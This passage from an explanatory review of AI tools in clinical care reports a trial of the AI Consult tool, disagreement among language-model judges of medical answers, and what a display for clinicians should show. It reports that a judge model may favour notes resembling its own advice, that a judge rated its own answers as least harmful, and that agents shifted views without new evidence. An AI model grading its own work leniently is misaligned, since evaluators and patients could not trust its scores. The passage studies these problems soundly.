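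After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results may point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Treatment seldom failed in either group, which left little room for improvement.

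The notes did improve, with experts more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, but the trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool.

The trial also shows how officers responded to a reviewer's objections. Across 1,000 red alerts that experts examined, officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

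The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those involved advice the experts had not rated as safe, so at least 634 involved advice they had rated as safe. In this setting, officers failed to act on a correct objection more often than they trusted the AI blindly. The physicians in the NOHARM study similarly left good suggestions out of their plans.

However, the experts looked only at red alerts. They did not check how often AI Consult gave a green signal to a bad plan, so the trial gives no miss rate for the reviewer.

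### AI judges and human judges

Researchers often use language models to grade medical answers because physicians' time is expensive, but the choice of grader can change the result. In the 2025 AI Consult study, GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool, while physicians found 13% fewer. For diagnostic errors, the reductions were 19% and 16%. AI Consult used GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 may have favoured notes that reflected advice similar to its own. It may also have detected errors that the physicians missed.

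AI judges can disagree with each other even more. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study by Nasser that measured agreement between language models with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored about 0.042, although each was consistent with itself.

In their own system, five models scored 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. The correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.23 to 0.53 and was highest between the strictest model and the most lenient one. These two largely agreed about which answers were worse but not about how bad the answers were.

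A fixed threshold is therefore risky when a single model applies it, since a strict judge will flag many answers that a lenient one passes. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa instead use the median of the five scores, and flag an answer if the median for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. This limits the influence of one unusual score, even when that score is correct. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.2, so the 0.9 doesn't trigger a flag.

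The system flagged 13.4% of answers to one set of licensing exam questions. Without physicians' ratings of the same answers, we can't know how many of those flags were correct. The judge that had also written all the answers gave the lowest harm scores on average.

The NOHARM grader, by contrast, agreed well with physicians, but it only had to match each answer to actions they had already rated. A language model seems to be a safer judge when clinicians have written the marking scheme than when it has to decide for itself how harmful an answer could be.

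### What a clinician needs to see

A doctor who receives only "DECAF score 3, mortality about 15%" can do little except trust the result or redo the assessment. The table shows what a pipeline could display beside that result for the woman with COPD.

| Information | Example | What the doctor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source values | "Atrial fibrillation: no. Source: today's heart tracing. Old letters not used." | See that the source doesn't cover past episodes |
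| Dissent | "The executor entered no. The reviewer found past episodes in a letter." | Read the letter and decide |
| Changes between rounds | "Score changed from 4 to 3 in round 2. No new evidence." | Ask why the agents dropped a point |
| Unresolved objections | "The reviewer still objected after the last attempt." | Treat the answer as disputed |

Clinicians most need source values to catch the extraction errors that RiskAgent's reviewer rarely removed. The display should show the source's original words and date, since a summary can repeat the executor's mistake. It should also list what the agent did not look at. In the pancreatitis case, every source Decision2Care used was genuine, but the useful clue was a blood test it hadn't ordered.

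The psychiatry clinicians who tried CHORAL found dissent between agents useful, but it is easy to lose when a final agent writes a summary or a program takes a median. Changes between rounds also deserve attention, because agents in the MedAgentAudit study sometimes changed their views without new evidence. If the display shows only the last round, clinicians can't tell whether three agents agreed from the start or changed their views to match each other.

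All this information takes time and attention to read. In the Decision2Care study, clinicians spent a median of 1.2 minutes reviewing each prediction, after 3.4 minutes making their own. They would not have had time to read a long conversation between agents as well. AI Consult's developers found that officers began to ignore warnings when the tool raised too many. A sensible display would put unresolved objections first and keep the rest one click away.

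A pipeline could also ask doctors to record their own view before they see the agent's, as the CORA study did. This takes longer, but it gives doctors an independent answer to compare with the agent's. Chanda and colleagues did not test whether recording a view first reduces false reliance.

None of these studies compared doctors who saw dissent and unresolved objections with doctors who saw only the final answer. The CORA results are a reason to test this before assuming that more information helps, because a source that seems to support a wrong answer can be worse than no source. A useful trial would plant realistic errors, including omissions, and count how many errors doctors catch and how many right answers they change with each display.
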